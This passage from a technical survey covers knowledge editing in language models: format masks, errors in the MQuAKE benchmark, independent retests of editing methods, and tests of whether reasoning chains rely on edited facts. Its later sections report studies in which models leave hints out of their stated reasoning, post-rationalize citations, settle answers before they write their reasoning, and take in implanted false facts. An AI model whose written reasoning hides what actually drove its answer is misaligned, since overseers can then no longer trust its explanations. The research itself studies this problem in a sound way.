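In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost no accuracy when asked for a format. But one of these three, GPT-5.4-nano, did much worse when a mask enforced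 formats other than JSON. Its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points with XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that the mask does no harm in a fair comparison, where the prompt and the reasoning are fixed and the mask permits the correct answer. At each token of that answer, masking divides the token's probability by Z, the total probability of all permitted tokens before masking. Because Z is at most 1, masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer.

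This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. If "Lima" is the right answer in the San José example, its probability is 40% with or without the mask. The mask turns the 59.4% of outputs that were visibly invalid into "San José", which is also wrong but looks acceptable. A developer who would have discarded the invalid outputs and retried is worse off.

The two 2026 papers also count success differently. Nguyen and colleagues mark an answer wrong if a program cannot extract it in the required format, so they credit the mask with every answer it makes readable. Lee and colleagues look for the answer by other means when the format is broken, which removes most of that credit. They also apply the mask to both the reasoning and the answer, a case the proof does not cover. Nguyen and colleagues say that constraining the reasoning can help or hurt. Forcing models to begin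 with "Let's think step by step" usually raised accuracy, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

Both papers support letting the model reason freely and constraining only the answer. When Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary prose and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. This method roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that turns on the mask after the reasoning ends, within a single response, and adds fewer than 15 tokens. They also found that a mask helps more when it encodes information about the answer. In a task where the model joins the last letters of several names, requiring the right number of letters raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

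Masking only the final answer works better for formats than for edited facts, because the model can still reason from the old fact. To enforce an edit, the mask has to apply where the model states the fact. *ReFactX* (2025) lets the model reason in ordinary text but masks its output when it writes a fact, so the fact must come from a large index of Wikidata. In one example, a model gave the wrong birth date for the film director Danny Boyle without the mask and the right one with it. An edited index would enforce the Bucharest edit in the same way, but only if the model looked up Orwell's place of death instead of mentioning London in the unmasked text.

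## Results on corrected benchmarks and in independent tests

Most of the multi-hop scores in the previous sections come from MQuAKE or subsets of it. Many of MQuAKE's reference answers become wrong once the edit memory holds edits from many questions, and these errors lower the scores of the most faithful methods the most. Researchers who reran DeepEdit on other models also got far lower scores than the DeepEdit paper reported for OpenAI's models.

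### How Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues chose 37 common relations from Wikidata, such as "author" and "head coach", and kept only well-known entities, judged by the number of links in Wikipedia. They sampled chains of two to four facts from this smaller graph. GPT-3.5 wrote three questions for each chain, naming only the first entity. The researchers created each edit by replacing a fact's object with a random object of the same relation. They edited from one to all of the facts in a chain, and kept the edits only if the final answer changed.

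In one case, the question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. In reality, Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, and his employer, Pixar, is based in Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing.

For the temporal set, Zhong and colleagues compared two versions of Wikidata and found that most differences were changes in how the database classifies things. They therefore used only six relations, such as head of government, where a difference probably reflected a real event. The set has 1,868 questions with one edit each, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) counts only 96 different edits among them.

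Such datasets are expensive to build, and researchers had few alternatives for multi-hop questions. Zhong and colleagues had tested MeLLo on a subset of 3,000 counterfactual cases to save money, and later researchers used the same subset, MQuAKE-3K, to compare their scores with MeLLo's. It became the standard test for nearly every multi-hop editing method.

The benchmark guarantees that GPT-J can recall the unedited facts, but other models may not. Vicuna-7B could state all the original facts for only 62.4% of the chains, so some of its failures reflect gaps in its existing knowledge.

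### Errors in the reference answers

Zhong, Lu and colleagues audited MQuAKE in the paper that introduced GWalk. The main problem is that each case's reference answer takes account only of that case's own edits, while the memory also holds edits from other cases. Two edited cases can therefore conflict:

| | Case 1570 | Case 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who created the official language of the city where Matti Vanhanen works? | Who created the official language of the city where Housemarque is based? |
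| Edit | Helsinki's official language: Finnish → Black Speech | Creator of Finnish: Mikael Agricola → William Shakespeare |
| Reference answer | J. R. R. Tolkien | William Shakespeare |
| Correct answer with both edits in memory | J. R. R. Tolkien | J. R. R. Tolkien |

Both chains pass through Helsinki. A method that applies every edit answers "Tolkien" to the second question and is marked wrong, while a method that misses the Helsinki edit may be marked right. When the edits from all 3,000 cases are applied together, 998 cases have such a conflict, so even a perfect method could hardly score above 67%. With the edits from 100 cases, 14 have one.

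In DeepEdit's own results, GPT-3.5 with a full memory answered 38.0% of MQuAKE-3K correctly (1,140 cases) and 53.7% of the 2,002 conflict-free cases (1,075). That leaves about 65 right answers on the other 998 cases, or 6.5%. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different memories, but it suggests that DeepEdit lost points for following the edits.

The conflicts are more common when researchers also test unedited cases. For example, one edit makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen. In another, unedited case, the question is which continent his country of citizenship is in, and the reference answer is still Asia. With 100 edited cases, such conflicts affect 2,013 of the 3,000 cases in MQuAKE-3K (67%) and 1,421 of the 1,868 temporal cases (76%). Most published scores avoid this problem because they come from tests on edited cases only, but a method can score well on those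 tests even if it ruins answers that should stay the same.

Another 672 cases have incomplete questions. One is meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions ask about Mohler's own religion, so a model can answer them without using any edit to his employer. Zhong, Lu and colleagues also found four duplicates and a contradiction, in which the Ford Mustang's manufacturer is Nintendo in one case and Fiat in two others.

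Correcting benchmark errors changes the scores of good methods much more than those of poor ones. On Vicuna-7B with 1,000 edited cases, MeLLo's score rose from 14.4% to 14.6%, while GWalk's rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B and all cases edited, GWalk scored 39.6% on the original set and 71.4% after conflicts between edited cases were removed.

### What MQuAKE-2002 and MQuAKE-hard fixed

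Wang and colleagues had already found the 998 conflicting cases and deleted them to make MQuAKE-2002. The deletion makes the reference answers consistent when every remaining case is edited and nobody tests unedited cases, but it does not fix the incomplete questions.

The deletions also changed the kind of question that the benchmark contains, as the four-hop cases show.

| Edits in a four-hop case | Cases in MQuAKE-3K | Cases in MQuAKE-2002 |
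|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 7 |
| 2 | 246 | 20 |
| 3 | 262 | 116 |
| 4 | 268 | 268 |

An edit from another case can interfere only at an unedited hop, so nearly all the long questions that mix old and new facts were removed. Edits cover 67% of all hops in MQuAKE-3K, 81% in MQuAKE-2002 and 100% in MQuAKE-hard. Because DeepEdit favors edited facts, this shift, rather than the corrected answers, may explain part of its higher score on MQuAKE-2002.

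Wang and colleagues say they chose the 429 four-edit cases in MQuAKE-hard from outside MQuAKE-3K, but only 168 such cases exist, because the full benchmark has 436 four-edit cases and 268 of them are in MQuAKE-3K. At least 261 of the MQuAKE-hard cases must therefore also be in MQuAKE-3K. These cases are in MQuAKE-2002 too, which kept all 268, so good results on MQuAKE-2002 and MQuAKE-hard do not independently confirm each other.

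In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues issued their own correction, often called MQuAKE-CF-3K-v2. It removes the conflicts between edited cases, but 633 questions remain incomplete. When researchers edit 100 cases and also test the unedited ones, 1,643 of the 3,000 cases still have a wrong reference answer.

### How masking repairs the rest

MQuAKE-Remastered, the corrected benchmark by Zhong, Lu and colleagues, keeps almost every case. They rewrote the questions with Llama-3.1-405B, removed duplicates and, where edits directly contradicted each other, changed the less common one.

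They handle the remaining conflicts by masking. Before each question, a program checks the hops that should be unedited and temporarily removes from the memory any edit with the same subject and relation as one of those hops. For case 1968, it hides the edit about Helsinki's language, so Shakespeare becomes the correct answer. Masking removes at most four edits for a four-hop question, and the memory may hold thousands, so the search remains almost as hard.

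Masking makes each reference answer valid, but the model sees a slightly different set of facts for each question, whereas a working system has to use one memory for every question. Masking also does not work for methods that edit weights, because they cannot hide an edit for one question and restore it for the next. For these methods, Zhong, Lu and colleagues selected 6,334 cases whose edits are compatible.

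### DeepEdit in other people's tests

Liu, Zhu and colleagues retested DeepEdit, MeLLo and PokeMQA when they introduced IRAKE. The table gives their percentages with all edits in memory.

| Model and method | 2002, multi-hop | 2002, hop-wise | Hard, multi-hop | Hard, hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MeLLo | 14.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, DeepEdit | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, PokeMQA | 36.8 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 17.1 |
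| Llama-3-8B, IRAKE | 55.2 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MeLLo | 34.9 | 22.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepEdit | 38.1 | 25.6 | 12.4 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, PokeMQA | 44.8 | 33.8 | 29.8 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, IRAKE | 50.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MeLLo | 17.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepEdit | 20.5 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, PokeMQA | 34.7 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 15.0 |
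| GPT-4o-mini, IRAKE | 46.8 | 42.1 | 32.1 | 24.7 |

On MQuAKE-hard, DeepEdit scored 7.2% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 48.0% in its own paper with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. That is about 31 right answers instead of 206, a difference too large to be chance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues use the more lenient scoring rule, which accepts a right answer to any of the three phrasings of a question, so the scoring should have narrowed the gap.

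The retest used a different model with a different interface, though. DeepEdit was designed for models that continue an unfinished text, and GPT-4o-mini is a chat model, so the retest may have needed a different prompt. The new scores are similar to those Wang and colleagues got with Llama-2 (12.9% on MQuAKE-2002 and 7.0% on MQuAKE-hard). DeepEdit may work well only with models that fit its prompts and can act as reliable verifiers, or the retest may have adapted it poorly. Rerunning the test on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for September 2026.

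The retest also contradicts the claim that DeepEdit is faster than MeLLo. On MQuAKE-2002, DeepEdit took 18.1 seconds per case and MeLLo 7.2, although DeepEdit generated fewer tokens. The verifier calls probably account for the extra time.

IRAKE's lead should also be read with caution, because the library of 500 solved cases it draws on may include test questions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues sampled the library from a training set of 9,218, which is the size of the whole counterfactual benchmark. Without the library, IRAKE still scored 51.6% on MQuAKE-2002 and 37.1% on MQuAKE-hard with Llama-3-8B, well ahead of PokeMQA.

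Zhong, Lu and colleagues got even lower scores for DeepEdit. On the 6,334 compatible cases, it stayed below 1% with both Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, whatever the number of edits, while GWalk scored between 54% and 62%. They attribute the failure to the models, which did not follow the format of the worked examples and often wrote irrelevant text. The scores show that the method is fragile, but they are almost no evidence of whether the four constraints are useful, because the program cannot check steps it cannot recognise.

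The auditors seem unlikely to have set up DeepEdit carelessly, since two of them, Yiwei Wang and Kai-Wei Chang, are among DeepEdit's four authors. But GWalk is the auditors' own method, so they had a strong incentive to make its prompts work on these models.

Which method scores higher can depend on the model. On the corrected 3,000 cases, with all of them edited, DeepEdit scored 12.6% and MeLLo 2.3% with Llama-3-8B, but with Qwen2.5-7B DeepEdit scored 5.4% and MeLLo 23.1%. The score can also depend on who runs the test. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured 14.3% for MeLLo with Llama-3-8B on MQuAKE-2002, about six times the 2.3% above. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

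The audit also suggests that PokeMQA's classifiers partly learned the benchmark. With Mistral-7B, PokeMQA correctly answered 27.4% of the edited questions in the training portion and 4.0% in the test portion. The test portion is harder, but the accuracy of GWalk, which needs no training, fell only from 57.7% to 47.5%.

With Llama-3-8B and the edits from many questions in memory, GWalk scored between 60% and 79% on the two-hop questions in a second benchmark, RippleEdits, compared with between 35% and 50% for MeLLo. Neither paper compares GWalk with IRAKE, so it is unknown which performs better.

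### Right answers with wrong chains

The gap between multi-hop and hop-wise accuracy shows how often a method reaches the right answer through a wrong chain. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report these percentages for GPT-4o-mini on MQuAKE-2002 with edits from 100 cases.

| Method | Multi-hop accuracy | Hop-wise accuracy | Right answers with a right chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 22.9 | 11.5 | 50 |
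| DeepEdit | 34.6 | 17.5 | 51 |
| PokeMQA | 38.3 | 27.4 | 71 |
| IRAKE | 51.5 | 46.6 | 90 |

About half of DeepEdit's right answers came with a wrong chain. On MQuAKE-hard with all edits, only about three of its 31 right answers had a correct chain. Measurement error could explain some of the gap, because DeepEdit writes full sentences and a program has to extract the intermediate answers from them.

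MeLLo, DeepEdit and IRAKE had higher hop-wise accuracy on MQuAKE-2002 with 100 edited cases than with one, on all three models. Adding distracting edits should not raise accuracy, so the two settings may have used different samples of questions.

A model can get the right answer without the right chain by copying it from an edit. In the WALL-E case, the edit about the University of Glasgow already contains "Beijing". Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, found that an edit contains the final answer in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases. They ran MeLLo on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than those in the other retests, and supplied only the edits each question needed. It answered 56.8% of those 1,852 cases correctly, which, combined with their overall results, implies 22.1% on the remaining cases. For PokeMQA, the figures are 60.2% and 43.6%. Copying could explain the difference, but the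 remaining cases are also harder because the model has to supply the last fact itself.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model to answer edited questions, so their method does not use a frozen model. When they rewarded correct final answers and the right format, multi-hop accuracy reached 95.6%, but only 29.7% of the intermediate answers were correct. When they also rewarded good intermediate steps, that share rose to 87.2%, but multi-hop accuracy was almost unchanged at 95.5% and so did not reflect the improvement.

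### Accuracy on unedited questions

Zhong, Lu and colleagues also tested the unedited cases, using masking to keep those cases' reference answers valid. The table shows percentages for the 3,000 corrected cases when 1,000 of them were edited.

| Model and method | Edited cases | Unedited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DeepEdit | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, GWalk | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepEdit | 10.0 | 12.8 |
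| Llama-3.1-8B, GWalk | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MeLLo | 23.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepEdit | 6.3 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GWalk | 68.4 | 63.4 |

These results are much worse for DeepEdit than the locality test in its own paper, in which GPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed. With just one edited case, DeepEdit on Llama-3-8B answered 22.9% of the unedited questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for GWalk. Increasing the number of edited cases to 1,000 lowered DeepEdit's accuracy by another eight points, so the large memory is only a small part of the reason. GWalk uses the model's own answers when it finds no edit, so Llama-3-8B could evidently answer most of the questions unaided. DeepEdit's procedure must have interfered, either through formatting failures or because the verifiers accepted irrelevant edits.

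### Tests from 2026

Researchers still use MQuAKE, often with small models. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses GPT-2, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) uses three models with seven or eight billion parameters. *EngramEdit* (2026) also tests its method on 3,000 of MQuAKE's counterfactual cases. *HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports relative improvements in hop-wise accuracy of 96% on counterfactual edits and 21% on temporal edits over the strongest earlier method.

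There appears to be no published test of DeepEdit, MeLLo, PokeMQA, IRAKE or GWalk on the leading models of late 2026. Those models would probably follow the prompt formats, which would remove the most obvious cause of the scores below 1%. But much of their reasoning is hidden, which makes steps harder to check and hop-wise accuracy harder to measure.

Comparisons with published scores can also mislead. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports 75.0% for its method, SYNAPSE, on edited test questions from MQuAKE-Remastered, almost 42 points above GWalk. That puts GWalk at 33.3%, the same score it has in the audit with 100 edited cases. All the audit's test scores in that setting are multiples of one ninth, so GWalk's score was probably calculated from nine questions.

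Real updates have received even less attention. MQuAKE's temporal set ends in April 2023, and many newer models learned the updated facts during training. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.8% of the two-hop questions correctly before any editing. Zhong and colleagues had left Vicuna-7B out of their temporal test because they expected this problem. On the corrected temporal set, with all edits in memory, Llama-3-8B scored 34.7% with DeepEdit and 84.0% with GWalk, but the model may have answered some questions from knowledge already in its weights.

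Even so, *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) takes its real-world changes from this set. A proper test would use events that happened after a model was trained, but no such test appears to exist for these five methods.

Counterfactual edits avoid the problem of facts the model has already learned, but *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) points out that random replacements can be implausible, and that what a model has already learned about the new object can distort the result. When an edit needs a new person, its dataset instead uses an invented one with a short biography. The paper uses this material to train facts into a model's weights, but it could also test an edit memory, since a frozen model cannot have learned anything about an invented person.

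## What a satisfied constraint shows about the knowledge the model used

Suppose an edited system answers "North America" to the Orwell question and every step in its chain passes the checks. Saying that the model now "uses" the new facts could mean several different things, and even a correct chain would leave some of them unsettled. In the retest by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, about half of DeepEdit's correct answers came with a wrong chain.

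### Four senses of using a fact

| Claim | What it means for the Orwell question |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The answer is the one the edits imply, North America |
| Citation | The written reasoning states that Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America |
| Dependence | The system would have answered differently if the edits had been different |
| Reliance elsewhere | The model would also use the edits in other tasks, such as planning a tour of places in Orwell's life |

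Agreement can result from a lucky guess or from a schema that permits only "North America". Citation adds only that certain sentences appear in the text, and a model can write a sentence and then base its answer on something else. Dependence does not require citation, because a fact in the prompt can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Even if the answer to one question depends on the edits, the answer in the next task may not, because the program may fail to find them.

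The editing methods differ in which claims they support.

| Method | Agreement | Citation | Dependence | Reliance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | Likely | Not required | Likely, though the model can ignore the facts | Possible while the facts stay in the prompt |
| Step checks (DeepEdit) | Likely if the search finds the facts | Certain for each fact the program inserts | Partly built in | Only where the same program runs |
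| Contrastive decoding | Usually more likely than with the prompt alone | Not required | Measurable at each token | Possible while the facts stay in the prompt |
| Token masks over a graph | Certain for each fact the mask covers | Certain if the model has to write the path | Built in | None where the mask is off |
| Weight editing | Likely for the edited prompt | Not required | On the changed weights | Weak in most tests |

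With contrastive decoding, the program can record at each token whether adding the fact changed the most likely choice. The other methods need a separate test for this.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers have used hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning cites the information its answer depends on. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases the answer depends on the hint, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

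Anthropic researchers used this test in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports those figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as an appeal to the user's opinion. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs with hints. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

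These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead.

A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it. Brevity may explain much of the difference, since a short answer has little room for acknowledgements. Either way, an editor who sees only the final answer misses most of them.

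An edited fact resembles a hint, because both are supplied text that can change an answer. Young cites another study, on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correct edit is closer to a helpful hint, so a model may not acknowledge it, even though it should have less reason to leave out legitimate evidence.

The opposite error is to cite a source that did not influence the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer without using the documents and then cites one that supports it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also found that three search agents trained with rewards for correct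 answers post-rationalized about as often as the model they came from, with one doing slightly worse. In the Orwell example, a post-rationalizing model would guess North America and then cite the Bucharest edits as justification.

### Whether the written steps move the answer

Hint tests give one verdict for a whole response. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure individual steps. They cut the reasoning off before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. Then they do the same with the step included. The difference is the step's advantage,

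A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding the step a.

Suppose an editor tries this on the Orwell chain with both edits in the prompt. After "The writer of 1984 is George Orwell", 10 of 50 continuations end at "North America". After the editor adds "George Orwell died in Bucharest", 45 do. The estimated advantage is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so the step evidently matters. But if 48 of 50 continuations had already ended at "North America" before the step was added, it could have added at most 0.04, even if it looked relevant.

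A fact may be relevant even when the advantage is small, because the model might have written an equivalent step in nearly every continuation. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage.

In one set of mathematics tests, only 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its thinking mode clearly changed the chance of its final answer by more than ten percentage points. Other language models were poor at identifying those steps from the text. The best of them without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, achieved about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. DeepEdit's verifiers have an easier task because they check only whether a step fits the chain, but passing that check doesn't show whether the step had any effect on the answer.

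Du and colleagues also applied their measure to 100 stories in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. Qwen3-1.7B, now with thinking on, judged the author not to be in the wrong in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it. Adding the cue also reduced the share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, from 58% to 15%. The cue had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began. An edit at the top of a prompt could have the same effect, and the reasoning that followed would then agree with the edit but contribute little to the answer.

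In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from the models' activations at each point in their reasoning. They compared the classifiers with a language model that read only the text. On MMLU, where most questions require recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two kinds of prediction improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

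Each hop of a knowledge-editing question is mostly recall, so a model could decide on "Europe" early and write out a chain afterwards. But no model can have memorised the answer to a whole edited chain, because the chain combines invented facts.

Even so, a capable model may be able to combine the facts without writing anything down. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions when it had to reply immediately, while GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. The Gemini figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be turned off, and some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

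A smaller test in the same post is closer to knowledge editing, because the prompt supplied the facts in a table for each hop. When the prompt also repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three facts perfectly and four facts more than 75% of the time, again without written steps. Such a model could combine the two Bucharest edits without needing the chain it writes out.

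### Training a model to write correct steps

Wu and colleagues use training to bring the steps into line with the answers. Their method, Reason-KE++, begins with 718 worked solutions that a larger model wrote. Each solution acknowledges the relevant edits, breaks the question into sub-questions and answers them in turn. After the model has learned to imitate these, reinforcement learning adjusts it further with the reward

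R = αR_process + (1 − α)R_outcome

R_outcome compares the final answer with the reference. R_process depends on the number of sub-questions, their similarity to the reference sub-questions, and the share of correct intermediate answers. The weight α sets the balance between the two, and any response in the wrong format scores −1.

When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the model got 94.7% of final answers right, but only 19.0% of its responses had the right number of sub-questions and only 16.3% of the intermediate answers were right. About a quarter of the responses broke the required format, which is too few to explain either low figure.

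The largest improvement came from adding a reward for the right number of sub-questions. The share of correct intermediate answers rose from 29.7% to 78.2%, although those answers did not yet earn any reward. Some of that increase may come from the scoring, since a program can't easily match intermediate answers to the reference when the number of steps differs.

Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's reasoning as faithful, but the reward only compares the model's text with a reference. It doesn't test what happens to the answer when a fact changes, so a model could learn to write correct steps without relying on them.

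The main example is also weaker than the paper suggests. An edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer has its headquarters. An earlier version of the method answered "Houston", which the paper presents as old knowledge overriding the edit. But the model had applied the edit. It gave the wrong location for NASA's headquarters, which is in Washington and which no edit had changed.

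Reason-KE++ is not a frozen-model method, because its training changes the weights. The prompt still supplies the new facts, so an editor can replace them without retraining the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use the method.

### Reasoning that the constraint does not reach

A program can constrain only the text it can read or mask, which excludes the hidden reasoning of most commercial models.

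Suppose DeepEdit's program prompts such a model to continue from "George Orwell died in Bucharest", and the model returns the step "Bucharest is in Europe". The program can replace this step with the edited fact, but it can't replace the hidden reasoning that produced the step, and the next request starts more hidden reasoning. If the program corrects enough steps, the final answer may still be right, but the visible chain will be largely the program's corrections.

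### A substitution test for outsiders

An outsider can test whether an answer depends on the edit memory, without seeing any reasoning, by changing the memory and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. They can replace the object of a stored fact, remove the fact, or add one that should make no difference. The table shows what to expect from a system that chains the stored facts, one that copies any continent it finds in the memory, and one that ignores the memory.

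| Change to the memory | Chains the facts | Copies a continent | Ignores the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | North America | North America | Europe |
| Orwell died in Cairo instead of Bucharest | Africa | North America | Europe |
| Bucharest is in South America instead of North America | South America | South America | Europe |
| Remove the edit about Orwell's death | Europe | North America | Europe |
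| Remove the edit about Bucharest's continent | Europe | Nothing to copy | Europe |
| Add "Agatha Christie died in Lima" | North America | North America | Europe |

Before any change, copying and chaining give the same answer. Changing the place of Orwell's death to Cairo distinguishes them, because the memory still contains "Bucharest is in North America" but the chain no longer uses that fact. Removals are less useful for this, because after a removal the right answer is "Europe", which a system that never consulted the memory would also give.

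The irrelevant fact tests for the opposite fault. If the answer changes to South America, the system is probably following whatever it retrieves. "Orwell worked in Cairo" would be a harder test, because the search is more likely to return it.

Several recent papers use tests of this kind and suggest ways to choose the replacements. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) swaps a capital for another real capital and an author for another real author, so the type of answer stays the same. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage, gives one fact a different invented value in each, and asks the same question about both. An editor could likewise place Bucharest on an invented continent called Velmora. A system that answers "Velmora" can only have got the name from the memory. With real continents, a random guess would match one replacement about one time in seven, so the test needs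 several replacements.

*Context or Knowledge* also checks beforehand whether the model knows the original fact, by replacing the informative text with neutral filler. Anyone editing a model's knowledge should run the same check on the new fact. If the model already learned in training who became prime minister last month, removing the edit will not change its answer, even if the system used the edit when it was present.

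Answers vary between runs on many interfaces, so the editor should first repeat the question with the memory unchanged to see how often the answer changes. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of replacements tried. If the editor tries 20 randomly chosen replacements and the answer follows every one, the editor can be 95% confident that it would follow at least 86% of similar replacements.

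A test based only on the model's answer can miss partial dependence on supplied facts. In the contrastive decoding example, the edit made "Bucharest" twenty times as likely, yet "London" remained the top token. An editor with access to probabilities can use the measure from *Search From the Start* (2026), which is how much log P(1879) − log P(1889) changes when the model is given text that puts Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879. The change was larger for the paper's own model, whose pretraining included search, than for the baseline models, but the paper's model did worse without supplied text. How strongly a model depends on supplied facts therefore depends partly on its training.

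Researchers with access to a model's internals can replace an intermediate idea instead of a stored sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, though they also found that a direct path from the question to the answer operated alongside it. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

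### When the program supplies the dependence

Passing the substitution test shows that a system depends on the stored facts for that question in that wording. The system would also pass if those facts were false. The test does not show that the search would find an edit about Orwell if the question used his real name, Eric Blair. It also does not show whether the system used the visible chain to reach its answer, or whether the model or the program around it was responsible for the pass.

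In DeepEdit, the program causes much of the answer's dependence on the edit. If the editor replaces Bucharest with Cairo and the search works, the program writes "George Orwell died in Cairo" into the chain whatever the model predicted. The model still has to continue from Cairo to Africa, so the test measures something about the model at that hop, but at the previous hop it mainly measures the search and the verifiers.

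With a token mask, even a program that picks permitted tokens at random could pass the test once it had entered the right branch. In the tree for *1984*, on the branch for the city where Orwell died, the mask would allow only "Bucharest" and then "North America". After the edit to Cairo, it would allow only "Cairo" and then "Africa". The program would need no information about Orwell to produce either answer. The language model's contribution is to choose the right branch, so a better test of the model would keep the facts fixed and change the question from where Orwell died to where he was born.

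To estimate how much the model itself contributes, an editor can run the same substitutions twice, once with the full system and once with the facts in the prompt and no constraint. Suppose the answers follow 95% of the substitutions in the first run and 60% in the second. The constraint then accounts for the other 35 points. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but the 95% should not count as evidence of what the model has learned.

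*Position* (2026) describes a related test of stated reasons. The test changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. It is more informative when the model itself generated the sentence citing the fact. If DeepEdit inserted the sentence, the test examines a reason supplied by the program.

### How deeply models accept an implanted fact

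All of these tests concern one question at a time. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B to find out whether the model would use them in other tasks. They measured "belief depth", which has three parts: whether the model applies a fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact under challenge, and whether its activations represent the fact as they represent true statements.

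The facts ranged from invented events after the model's training to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each one, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They then compared three ways of implanting it:

- For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the best one.
- For weight editing, they broke the description into single statements and inserted them with AlphaEdit.
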